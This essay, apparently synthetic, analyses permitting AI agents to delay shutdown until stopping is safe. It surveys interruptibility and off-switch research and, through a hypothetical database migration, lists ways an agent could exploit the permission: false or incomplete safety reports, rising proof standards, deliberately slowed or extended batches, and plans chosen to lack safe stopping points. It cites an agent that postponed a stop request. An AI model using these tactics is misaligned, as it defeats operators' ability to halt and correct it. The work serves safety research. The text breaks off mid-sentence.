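# Letting an AI agent delay shutdown until it is safe to stop: how the permission can be exploited and how it can be limited

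## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task, and permission to wait

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. It has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and payment services, so its output changes things in the world. The people who run an agent sometimes need to stop it for maintenance, to install an upgrade, or because it may be about to damage something. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the last of these as the most important reason.

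A stop request is an instruction from an authorised person or system telling the agent to stop what it is doing. The word "authorised" matters because agents can obey too readily. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies regulate the halting of machines, describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

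Stopping even a perfectly obedient agent can be a problem, because some activities do harm if they break off midway. Much of the writing on shutdown instead concerns agents that might resist it. Engineers have long dealt with the problem of interruption in other machines. Perez explains that operators cannot just cut the power to a chemical plant, because the running process keeps hot, pressurised and reactive substances under control. A sudden halt can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained staff bring the plant down in a set order. Even escalators have a gradual stop for ordinary halts as well as an immediate stop for emergencies, because the immediate stop can injure riders. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but it does not define that state.

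This is harder to pin down for agents, since their work can take almost any form. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that has begun to put up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Letting go of all its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but first taking down everything it has started to build would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping a software agent does not necessarily stop the jobs it has started and may even trigger new ones, for instance where another task starts automatically when the agent stops sending a regular signal.

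### A database move and a request at 14:03

In a hypothetical case, a payment firm has an agent move its database to a new server in 20 ten-minute batches. In each batch, the agent copies a group of accounts, then their payments, and then switches the firm's software to the new copies. The records are consistent only between batches. An operator sends a stop request at 14:03, three minutes into a batch, so the records won't be consistent until the batch ends at 14:10.

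A safe point is a moment, such as 14:10, when the agent can stop without causing significant harm. The stretch before it, when stopping would cause significant harm, is an unsafe interval. If the agent stopped at 14:03, some accounts on the new server would be missing their payments, and the firm's software might charge a customer twice or not at all. An engineer could not simply run the batch again, because that could duplicate payments. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that after an interruption, repeating a call that may already have changed something outside the agent could duplicate the operation.

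Waiting can also cause harm. If the operator sent the request because the agent is copying the wrong records, or because someone has stolen its passwords, the damage continues for seven more minutes while the agent works. Whether the agent should finish the batch depends on which harm is greater, and the agent may not know the operator's reasons for stopping it.

Current accounts of good behaviour mostly do not allow this. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, says that an agent responds safely to an interruption if it makes no further changes, holds or cancels queued work, preserves a checkpoint (a saved state from which work can resume), reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit confirmation before it resumes. An agent that acknowledges the signal and carries on working fails the test. This standard is sensible for work that can pause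 anywhere, but the agent moving the database would fail it at 14:03 for protecting the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a more demanding goal, that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. As planned, the database move falls short of that goal for nearly all of its 200 minutes.

### Safe interruptibility and its side effect

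*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the best-known formal treatment of interruption, deals with how interruptions affect what an agent learns, which is a different problem from when it is safe to stop one. It covers reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for trying to carry a box in to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A more capable agent could learn from the same experience to disable its shutdown button.

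Orseau and Armstrong proposed to keep interruptions out of the task altogether. Their scheme has three components. An interruption signal, I, turns on when, for example, an operator presses a button. An interruption policy, π_INT, then dictates the agent's actions in place of the policy π that the agent has learned; it might make a robot halt, or step back from a cliff. The last component, θ, is the probability that the signal takes effect. It starts below one, so that the agent still gets to explore, and rises towards one. The chance that the agent takes an action a after a history h is then

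θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

When the signal is on and θ is close to one, the first term dominates, so an override from outside the learned policy determines the agent's actions and what the agent has learned has almost no effect on them.

An agent is safely interruptible if, however often it is interrupted, its learned policy still tends towards the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning already meets this condition, given enough exploration, because it estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow. Sarsa does not, because it uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions affect its estimates. A small change to the algorithm fixes this. Leike and colleagues summarise the aim as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

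Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. Those incentives arise because, for almost any goal, an agent scores higher if it keeps running. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it stays open to correction even as it builds new subsystems. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes interruptibility as one subproblem of corrigibility, that of ensuring an agent does not learn from one interruption to avoid the next.

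But an agent that learns as if no interruption will come has no reason to prepare for one. Suppose that the database agent could choose between the 20 batches and a single unbroken run that takes three hours and leaves the records inconsistent until the end. The batches cost 20 minutes more, and all that the extra time buys is a set of places to stop. An agent that leaves stops out of its reckoning will take the unbroken run. (Plans built to be stoppable throughout would be better than either, but such an agent has no reason to look for them.)

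Soares and colleagues proved a version of this for another kind of design, utility indifference, which adds a correction to the agent's score so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. They showed that, until the button is pressed, such an agent acts exactly like one that believes the button will never be pressed. If it writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that the machines halt safely on command, however bad the consequences of their running on. The two designs are technically quite different, but both remove the incentive to prepare for a stop along with the incentive to prevent one, which suggests that the problem is not specific to either design.

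One reply is that the designers can do the preparing, by writing "finish the current batch, then halt" into the interruption policy. This works for situations they foresee, but less well for an agent that makes up its plan as it goes, since nobody knew when writing the policy that there would be batches. Orseau and Armstrong set aside the case in which the agent knows when it will be interrupted, say at two o'clock every night, and should arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does them little harm. They wrote that this case "may require a completely different solution".

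### The permission as a rule

Permission to delay is the obvious cheap solution. The designers do not try to write down in advance how every task should wind up, and leave it to the agent to go on until stopping is safe. As a rule: after a stop request, continue until the first moment judged safe, then stop. If the request arrives at time r, and J(t) equals 1 when someone judges stopping at time t to be safe and 0 otherwise, the stopping time is

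T = the earliest t ≥ r for which J(t) = 1.

If the judgement is correct, the database agent stops at 14:10. But the rule sets no latest time for stopping, so if J stays at 0, an agent can follow the rule and never stop. The rule also does not specify whose judgement J is. "Judged safe" covers four separate jobs, and different parties can do them.

Somebody has to define "safe". The firm might mean that every payment appears exactly once across the two servers, which will be true at 14:10. It might instead mean that the whole move is complete, which is hours away if the move has just begun. A more general standard is the condition Carey and Everitt call caution, under which shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than some neutral level. A definition as loose as "no significant disruption to customers" would fit almost any stopping time.

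Someone then has to check whether the definition is met. The firm's own monitoring software could count the records on both servers, or the agent could run the count and report the result. If the agent does the count, the firm has only the agent's report to tell it the state of the database.

The agent's control over the situation being measured is easier to overlook. Whether the records agree at 14:10 depends mostly on what the agent does between 14:03 and 14:10. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns from this to follow too closely. Adam's brake still works and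 he still decides when to use it, but his decision depends on the distance between the cars, which Bob's car now controls.

To end the delay, the firm could run a program that cuts off the agent's access to the servers once the count is correct, or it could trust the agent to quit.

In a chemical plant, these jobs are separate. Technical standards specify what the safety system must detect, sensors take the readings, and an automatic system drives the plant to its safe state when a reading crosses its threshold. The chemical reaction makes no plans and resists stopping, in Perez's phrase, "only through thermodynamics". If the database agent is told only to stop when it is safe to do so, it does all four jobs itself, and the operator who sent the request at 14:03 does none of them. The agent interprets the word "safe", queries the servers, does the work that determines what the queries return,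 and issues the command that ends its own run.

### Honest, mistaken and exploited delay

A delay can be honest, meaning that the agent keeps working because stopping would do harm and shuts down once stopping is safe. The database agent, for example, finishes copying the batch, cancels the job that would have started the next one, confirms at 14:10 that the records agree, and quits.

In a mistaken delay, the agent is wrong about the facts. Suppose it relies on a status page that the server refreshes only every 15 minutes. At 14:10 the records agree, but the page still lists the batch as incomplete, so the agent keeps checking until 14:15. A mistake can also make the agent stop too early. If the page had wrongly shown the batch as complete at 14:05, the agent would have stopped halfway through it, causing the harm that the permission was meant to prevent.

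In an exploited delay, the agent uses the permission to get on with the task. It starts the next batch a minute early, at 14:09, so the records disagree again at 14:10 and the agent reports that stopping would not be safe. It can repeat this at every boundary until the move is complete. This counts as exploitation even without malice or a hidden plan, as long as the agent keeps going because of the unfinished work rather than the danger to the records. If no batches remained after 14:10, the exploiting agent would stop then, whereas the agent with the stale status page would still run until 14:15.

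An operator sees only what actually happens. At 14:05 all three agents are copying records, and all three give the same explanation, that stopping now would leave the database inconsistent. At 14:12 the honest agent has stopped, but the other two still look alike. Checking the explanation against the database exposes only the mistaken agent, whose explanation is false by then. The exploiting agent passes the check because it has made its explanation true.

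Asking the agent for its reasons does not settle the matter either. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) labels the reasons that agents gave for not stopping, but cautions that these labels do not establish the underlying motivation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, concludes that how an agent is deployed, and not only the underlying model, largely determines how much people can find out about a failure and whether they can halt or reverse it. An operator who can query both servers and read a log of when each batch began might notice the early start at 14:09, but one who receives only the agent's status messages could not.

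An agent told to stop in the middle of a task has two possible reasons to continue, which are that work is left to do and that stopping would break something. These reasons nearly always occur together, as they do in the database move. To tell which one the agent responds to, an experimenter has to remove one and keep the other. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that does this. The agent performs a health check on a server and is told to halt after its first or second command. There is always more to check, but the commands only read data, so stopping at once breaks nothing, and an agent that continues cannot be protecting anything. A payment firm cannot run this test on its own database in the middle of a move, because stopping then would break something.

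## Why an agent with a task to finish tends to judge stopping unsafe

An agent with permission to delay shutdown will arguably let its unfinished work bias its judgement of when stopping is safe. Continuing serves its goal, and the permission lets it continue for as long as it judges that stopping would do harm. So when it is unclear whether stopping would do harm, the agent will tend to conclude that it would, and its errors will mostly be unnecessary delays rather than premature stops.

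The claim about goals is the best-known part. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The claim assumes only that the agent has a goal that shutdown would leave unfinished, not that it has a survival instinct.

An agent that very much wants to finish can estimate the danger of stopping correctly and still tend to judge stopping unsafe. Risk is a matter of degree, so an agent deciding whether stopping is "unsafe" has to choose how much risk is too much, and its desire to finish can influence that choice.

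Suppose that stopping now has a probability q of corrupting the payment firm's records, at a cost H, and that waiting one more minute removes the risk but costs the firm d. An agent that counts only these costs stops as soon as qH is less than d. If it also puts a value g on the work it gets done in that minute, it stops only when

qH < d − g.

With H at 1,000 and d at 100, the agent that ignores its task stops once the risk falls below 10%. An agent with g at 80 keeps running until the risk is below 2%. For an agent with g at 120, no risk is low enough, and it runs until it has no work left. At a risk of 5%, the first agent would report that stopping is safe and the other two would report that it is unsafe, though all three agree about the state of the database.

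### Delay without a lie

An agent can also overrun with no interest in the task at all. Suppose that the records already agree, that the agent checks them once a minute, and that each check wrongly returns "unsafe" with probability p, independently of the others. The agent always makes one check, and with probability p it is back where it started, so the expected number of checks N satisfies N = 1 + pN. That gives

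N = 1 / (1 − p).

| Chance that a check is wrong (p) | Expected checks before stopping | Chance of still running after 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% |

As p rises, the delay grows slowly at first and then very fast. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a check on average, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty.

A competent agent can end up with an error rate of 0.9 simply because its designers guarded against the opposite error, wrongly judging that it is safe to stop. During an unsafe interval, one such error is enough to stop the agent. Between 14:03 and 14:09 the database agent makes seven checks. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly returning "safe", the agent has a 52% chance of stopping in the middle of the batch. To bring that below 1%, the designers would have to cut the error rate per check to about 0.14%.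 The easy way to do this is to make the agent demand more evidence before it declares anything safe, but that also raises p once the records agree. A firm that cares mainly about its records may therefore make the agent this cautious on purpose without noticing that it has built in a long delay.

It is also optimistic to assume that the checks are independent, because an agent that has misunderstood what "consistent" means will misunderstand it again a minute later. Suppose that p is 0.01 in half of all cases and 0.99 in the other half. The average is still 0.5, but the expected number of checks is about 50 instead of 2, and almost all of them come from the half in which the agent is usually wrong. If the agent is always wrong in some cases, the expected number is infinite.

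### Why leave the timing to the agent?

Because of this tendency, an operator might prefer to keep the decision about when to stop. Economists study such choices as principal–agent problems, in which a principal, such as a company, has to get an agent, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their setting to these models, except that an artificial agent has no built-in conflict with its owner. The conflict appears because nobody can specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation, much as no contract can cover every contingency. Permission to delay shutdown has a similar gap, because it lets the agent decide what counts as "safe".

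Leaving the gap can still be worthwhile. Suppose half of all stop requests arrive when an immediate halt would cost the firm 100, and half when it would cost nothing. Each minute of delay costs 5, and a harmful moment takes five minutes to pass on average. An operator who can't tell these moments apart and always halts the agent at once loses an average of 50 per request. An agent that can tell them apart and has no stake in its task loses an average of 12.5. If the agent has a stake and adds k minutes to every stop, the average loss is 12.5 + 5k, so the operator does better to let it judge as long as k is under 7.5 minutes.

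The operator can also end a delay that has gone on too long, whereas she can't undo a stop that came too early. But she needs some way to end the delay and must be able to tell when to do it, and she let the agent choose the timing because she couldn't tell.

### When an agent defers to a human

The off-switch game is the standard model of why a machine might leave such a decision to a person. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative and being off is worth 0. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but does not know U. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

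Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait by comparing the expected value of waiting with that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot proceed. They proved that if she is rational, and so presses the switch exactly when U is negative, Δ is never below zero. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

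Suppose that finishing a batch is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, because the agent may be copying the wrong records. Finishing without asking is worth 8 − 6, or 2, on average. If the agent waits for the operator, she blocks only the bad batches, so waiting is worth 8 on average. Her decision to press the switch gives the agent information it lacks, and waiting for that information loses no value.

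This result assumes that operators send stop requests only at the right moment. If they did, the agent could halt as soon as it received one, without judging whether it was safe. A firm that lets the agent delay has already given up that assumption. It grants the permission because the operator at 14:03 may not know that a batch is half copied.

Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e. Waiting is now worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, which is still more than 2 as long as she errs less than 43% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the batch is good, finishing it without asking is worth 9.6, and the agent will defer to the same operator only if she errs less than about 3% of the time.

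Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile if the robot is unsure and the human is perceptive, but it stops being worthwhile as the robot grows more confident that the action is very good or very bad. If the robot thinks it knows U exactly, it will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool should not let its passenger switch it off.

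Later work supports the same two conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) lists the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's, and notes that people may be too slow, as in stock trading by the millisecond. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Building agents that doubt themselves could therefore help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

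The game is limited in that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information may have reason to disable its switch, investigate for itself, and then decide. An agent with permission to delay can do something close to this without touching the switch. After a shutdown request, it can keep running while it investigates whether stopping is wise and reaches its own conclusion.

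### Does a useful agent care when it stops?

The robot in the off-switch game has no goal except the human's. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley considers agents with other kinds of goals and asks which preferences would keep them both useful and easy to shut down. He states the difficulty as a set of theorems. Thorstad (2026) sets out one of them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* before disputing what it shows. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Suppose the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, takes better odds of a better result, and does not mind tampering with the button as such. It will then reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, or to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

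This is a problem only if an agent cares when it shuts down, and a second theorem makes it likely that a useful agent will. Take an agent whose job is to make money. To be useful, it must prefer a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1. Now add a short run that ends in early shutdown. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one, and if it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 one. Either way, it has a preference between the short run and at least one of the long runs, and adding long runs that earn $3, $4 and so on creates more such preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A further theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something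 now for more later will, in some situations, also give up something now to influence whether someone presses the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

An agent with permission to delay shutdown can gain extra running time by returning a verdict of "unsafe", which takes almost no effort and breaks no rule. Gaining the same time by blocking its shutdown button would take more effort and risk discovery.

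Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it shows much about agents that people have asked to stop. He compares such an agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it if left alone, but prefers to drop it when his owner tells him to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. A request is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. It also means that an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering in itself, because continuing against an order is different from continuing without one. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe will be hard to shut down, which he says needs further assumptions about how little the agent cares about human preferences.

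He raises a similar objection to the claim that self-preservation serves almost any goal. Agents may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and something that helps with one goal may hurt the set as a whole. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of Turner and colleagues' mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad illustrates the point against a model by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that in new situations an agent is equally likely to have any goal that fits its training. A person who has learned not to steal does not become as likely as not to steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one before.

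Thorstad's reply is stronger when the order is simply to stop, because the theorems don't rule out an agent that obeys when asked. It is much weaker when the order comes with permission to delay. The dog's owner said "drop it" without asking the dog to judge whether dropping it would do harm. If an agent is allowed to make that judgment, it can continue without disobeying anyone, so its respect for human wishes no longer works against its interest in the task. A routine request also gives the agent little evidence of danger. Thorstad expects agents to be more willing to honour an urgent request backed by good reasons than a bare announcement in the middle of a task, and the operator at 14:03 gave no reason. The theorems therefore don't establish that agents will abuse the permission, and experiments are needed to find out how strongly current agents lean towards their tasks.

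### Putting off a stop that the agent wants

Even an agent whose main goal is to be switched off can delay shutdown. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Conitzer examines a proposal to give an AI this goal as a failsafe. The AI sits inside a weak inner enclosure, with a fast and simple off switch just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. Its primary goal is to reach the switch, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to do useful work. An AI too weak to get out of the inner enclosure therefore does the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous gets out and switches itself off.

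Conitzer lists several reasons why such an AI might not press the switch straight away. It might first make major changes in the world so that its shutdown plan can't fail, or prepare backup plans in case it does. It might create other AI systems to check afterwards that it is really off. Or earlier training to complete every objective it receives might lead it to postpone the shutdown until it has done the secondary job as well as possible. Conitzer arrives at these possibilities by reasoning, and no one has observed them. But his informal proof that the scheme would be safe must assume that the AI presses the switch immediately.

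The last of these reasons is a desire to finish the work, but the others come from wanting to stop well. A database agent with no interest in the remaining batches could still verify the records a second time, then take a backup, then test the backup, each of which makes stopping a little safer. If there is always another such step, an agent instructed to stop safely could delay indefinitely.

The procrastination paradox is a purer case, in which an agent puts off an act that it fully intends to perform. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe it as a flaw in one way of building agents that reason about their own future versions. In the usual telling, an agent wants someone to press a button at some time and does not care when. It presses the button now unless it can prove that a later version of itself will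 see to it. The reasoning at each step goes like this:

1. My next version will follow the same rule that I do.
2. So it will either press the button or prove that a later version will see to it.
3. Whatever my next version proves is true.
4. So the button gets pressed whether or not I press it now, and I can leave it.

Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button, even though each has a proof that it will be pressed.

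The trouble comes from step 3. Yudkowsky's December 2013 workshop note, *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of mathematical theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Every theory in such a series can be true only in "nonstandard" models of arithmetic, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. For the button, this means the agents' shared belief that someone will press it is true only if the press can come at a step that no ordinary count reaches. Removing the trust creates a different problem, the Löbian obstacle. MIRI, the research institute that released Fallenstein and Soares's paper, summarises the problem by saying that an agent without that trust cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

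The paradox also requires unlimited time and an agent that values a later press as much as an earlier one. If there is a last step, the version that reaches it cannot leave the button to a later version and must press it, so the earlier proofs are correct. This is one argument for putting a deadline on any delay. If a press loses 1% of its value with each step, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving it to the next version is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses. The agent also presses if each later version has a small chance of failing to act, because leaving the button to the next version is then a risk.

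With "stop" in place of "press the button", this describes an agent that sincerely intends to stop at the next boundary between batches, and on reaching it, sincerely intends to stop at the one after. Language-model agents do not run on formal proofs, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, and a move of 20 batches ends anyway. An agent with an open-ended job, such as watching over a server, is closer to the theorem's conditions, since it has no last step and may judge that it loses nothing by waiting. If it values each further step of work, the paradox arises even without the formal logic, because each stopping point it considers is worse than the one after.

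### Would a well-aligned agent abuse the permission?

An agent that truly shared its operator's goals would not be biased towards continuing its task. It would value the next batch exactly as much as the firm does, so g would drop out of its calculation. It could still delay shutdown, because its checks can be faulty and it can know things that its operator does not.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cover private knowledge of this kind in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on only one version, with each equally likely, and only the assistant knows which. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code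 for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0, with a payoff of -1, but code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, with a payoff of -5.

If the assistant always asks before running anything, the best the human can do is refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their average payoff rises to 1.75. So a loyal assistant working for a perfectly rational person bypasses her half the time, and she benefits. Garber and colleagues also found that some natural corrections can make the assistant defer less, including giving the human more information and letting the two exchange a limited amount of it.

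One of their results suggests an alternative to letting the agent delay shutdown. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make every decision herself without making the outcome worse. The database agent could report at 14:03 that the records will disagree until 14:10, and the operator, who knows whether someone has stolen its passwords, could decide whether to stop it. This works if the report is complete, she can understand it, and there is time. Otherwise, even a loyal agent will sometimes keep running after a shutdown request that the operator had good reason to send.

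The reply also depends on people being able to build such agents and recognise them. Thornley gives three reasons to doubt this. Designers may reward the wrong behaviour because they can't always tell what an agent has done. An agent may learn the wrong goal even from the right rewards. And an agent with the wrong goal may behave well during training because doing so helps it pursue that goal later. If an operator could rule out all three problems, the permission would pose little risk.

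### Would indifference to shutdown remove the motive?

Another, less ambitious proposal is to build an agent that does not care whether it is on or off. This would remove one cause of overusing the permission to delay, but the faulty safety checks would remain, because checks can be faulty even when the agent has no motive to keep running. An exactly indifferent agent also has no reason to stop promptly, so any small consideration will decide whether it stops, including a doubtful judgment that stopping is unsafe.

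Thornley proposes a more robust design, an agent that has no preference between any two runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will take either one once you add a dollar to it, but someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may stay torn when the clown's salary goes up by a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the assumption of complete preferences rules it out. An agent with such gaps between long and short runs would not give anything up to change the length of its run, even if the longer one offered somewhat more. Designers could train for this by giving an agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose the length at random.

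Thorstad objects that an agent trained this way gives up rewards it could have collected. He describes a small grid world in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five, long enough to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but one trained this way presses it only some of the time, and would still do so however many coins the longer game contained.

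Permission to delay creates two further problems. First, Thornley's argument relies on people attaching at least a small penalty to any attempt by the agent to influence its shutdown, because the agent refuses to accept a penalty for doing so. The permission removes the penalty for delay, and an agent that picks at random among penalty-free options may stop at 14:10, 14:20 or much later. The firm could penalize each minute of delay, for instance by cutting the agent's computing budget. Second, the honest delay from 14:03 to 14:10 is also a choice between runs of different lengths. If Thornley's description is taken literally, the agent has no preference between stopping at once with the records corrupted and stopping seven minutes later with the records intact, so it has no reason to accept any penalty for the delay.

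## How an agent can make stopping unsafe, or make it look so

An agent with permission to delay shutdown can gain time by making stopping look dangerous or by making it dangerous. It can make stopping look dangerous, without changing the actual risk, by misreporting the situation to its overseers or by raising the standard of proof it requires before it calls anything safe. It can make stopping dangerous by prolonging an unsafe interval that has already begun or by choosing a plan that creates one. Anyone who inspects the database will then confirm that stopping is unsafe.

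### False reports and rising standards

At 14:10 the database agent has finished its batch and the records match. It falsely reports that 212 payments are still missing from the new server, and keeps running. An operator who can count the records herself will find that the report is false. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence that a decision to stop must be based on.

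An agent can mislead its operator without reporting anything false. Suppose that at 14:03 the agent could delete the half-copied batch from the new server in one minute and leave the old records in use. If it reports only that stopping now would leave accounts without their payments, the operator will wait until 14:10 for a safe point that she could have had at 14:04. To notice the omission, she has to know that the agent can undo a batch, which she can't learn by counting the records.

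An agent can delay shutdown without hiding anything by raising its standard of proof. Before the stop request, the agent took a matching count as proof that a batch had gone well, and moved on to the next. After the request, it points out that the counts can match while individual payments are wrong, and asks to check a random sample. If it finds no errors, it needs to check about 3,000 payments to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is wrong, about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. At 3,000 checks a minute, these samples take about 1, 10 and 100 minutes.

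A payment firm might reasonably want any of the three. The operator should worry about the change, because the agent had gone from batch to batch without sampling at all. The meaning of "finished" can shift in the same way. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, the language model Kimi K3 verified that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

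### Making the danger real

At 14:03 the agent has seven minutes of copying left. It could add a slow check after each record, so that the batch ends at 14:25, or add the next group of accounts to the current batch, so that the records agree only at 14:20. An agent with many commitments open at once can also delay the point at which it is safe to stop by letting each one overlap the next. The log may reveal this, since a 25-minute batch straight after a stop request looks odd among ten-minute ones, but a slow server would produce the same log.

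The last route is even harder to notice. Suppose that at 13:00 the agent chose the unbroken three-hour run over the 20 batches. When the stop request arrives at 14:03, the agent truthfully reports that the records will not agree until 16:00. It keeps to its usual standard of proof and works as fast as it can. Nothing it does after the request is suspicious, and when it chose the plan there was no request to disobey. The choice also has an innocent explanation, because the unbroken run finishes 20 minutes sooner.

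People have set up hazards of this kind against their employers. The US Justice Department's August 2025 press release *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes a software developer, Davis Lu, whose company had reduced his responsibilities and system access. He wrote code that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. When it placed him on leave in September 2019, the code ran and affected thousands of people.

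Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's computer network, made the network unsafe to power off and then lied about having the backups needed to restore it, as the California Court of Appeal described in *People v. Childs* (2013). He kept the settings of the core routers only in memory that was erased when the power went off. After a power cut or an attempt to reset the passwords, the routers would stay offline until he reloaded the settings himself. In July 2008 his managers reassigned him and asked for the passwords and backups. He gave them wrong passwords and said there were no backups, though he had a copy in his backpack. The city then postponed a planned power outage at its data centre, because losing power could have wiped the settings.

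Experiments that begin with a stop request cannot detect an agent that prepares a hazard beforehand. Biyani and colleagues insert stop requests into recorded work sessions that a different agent may have produced, so the agent being tested may not have chosen the plan it takes over. They measure only its response to the request. Such experiments therefore provide no evidence about how agents choose their plans.

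### Two decisions with a request between them

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a model that covers an agent's behaviour before a stop request as well as after it. The model runs in five steps:

1. The agent makes a first decision, D₁, such as which plan to follow.
2. The human either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or does not.
3. The agent makes a second decision, D₂, which includes whether to comply.
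4. The agent, along with any other agents it has created, either shuts down (S = 0) or does not.
5. The outcome is worth U to the human, where 0 is a neutral level.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. Its first decision shapes the conversation, which affects whether the person asks it to stop. Its second decision, D₂, is whether to stop or to open a new chat window and continue. The model separates D₂ from S, whether the agent actually shuts down, because an agent may decide to obey and be unable to, for instance if it has already created helpers that will not stop. The human may also be able to shut the agent down whatever it decides.

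For a task that unfolds over time, Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment as a separate problem. D₂ is then the decision at that moment, and D₁ is everything the agent did before it. If the database agent slows its copying at 14:05, then by 14:10 both the slowdown and the choice of plan at 13:00 are part of D₁.

Carey and Everitt then set three conditions. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

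The agent must be certain to shut down when it receives a request. The "do" means that someone imposes the request from outside the model, so the condition also covers requests the human would never have made.

The second condition is vigilance. Write x for the information the human has, and U₀ for what the outcome would be worth if the agent shut down. The human is vigilant if

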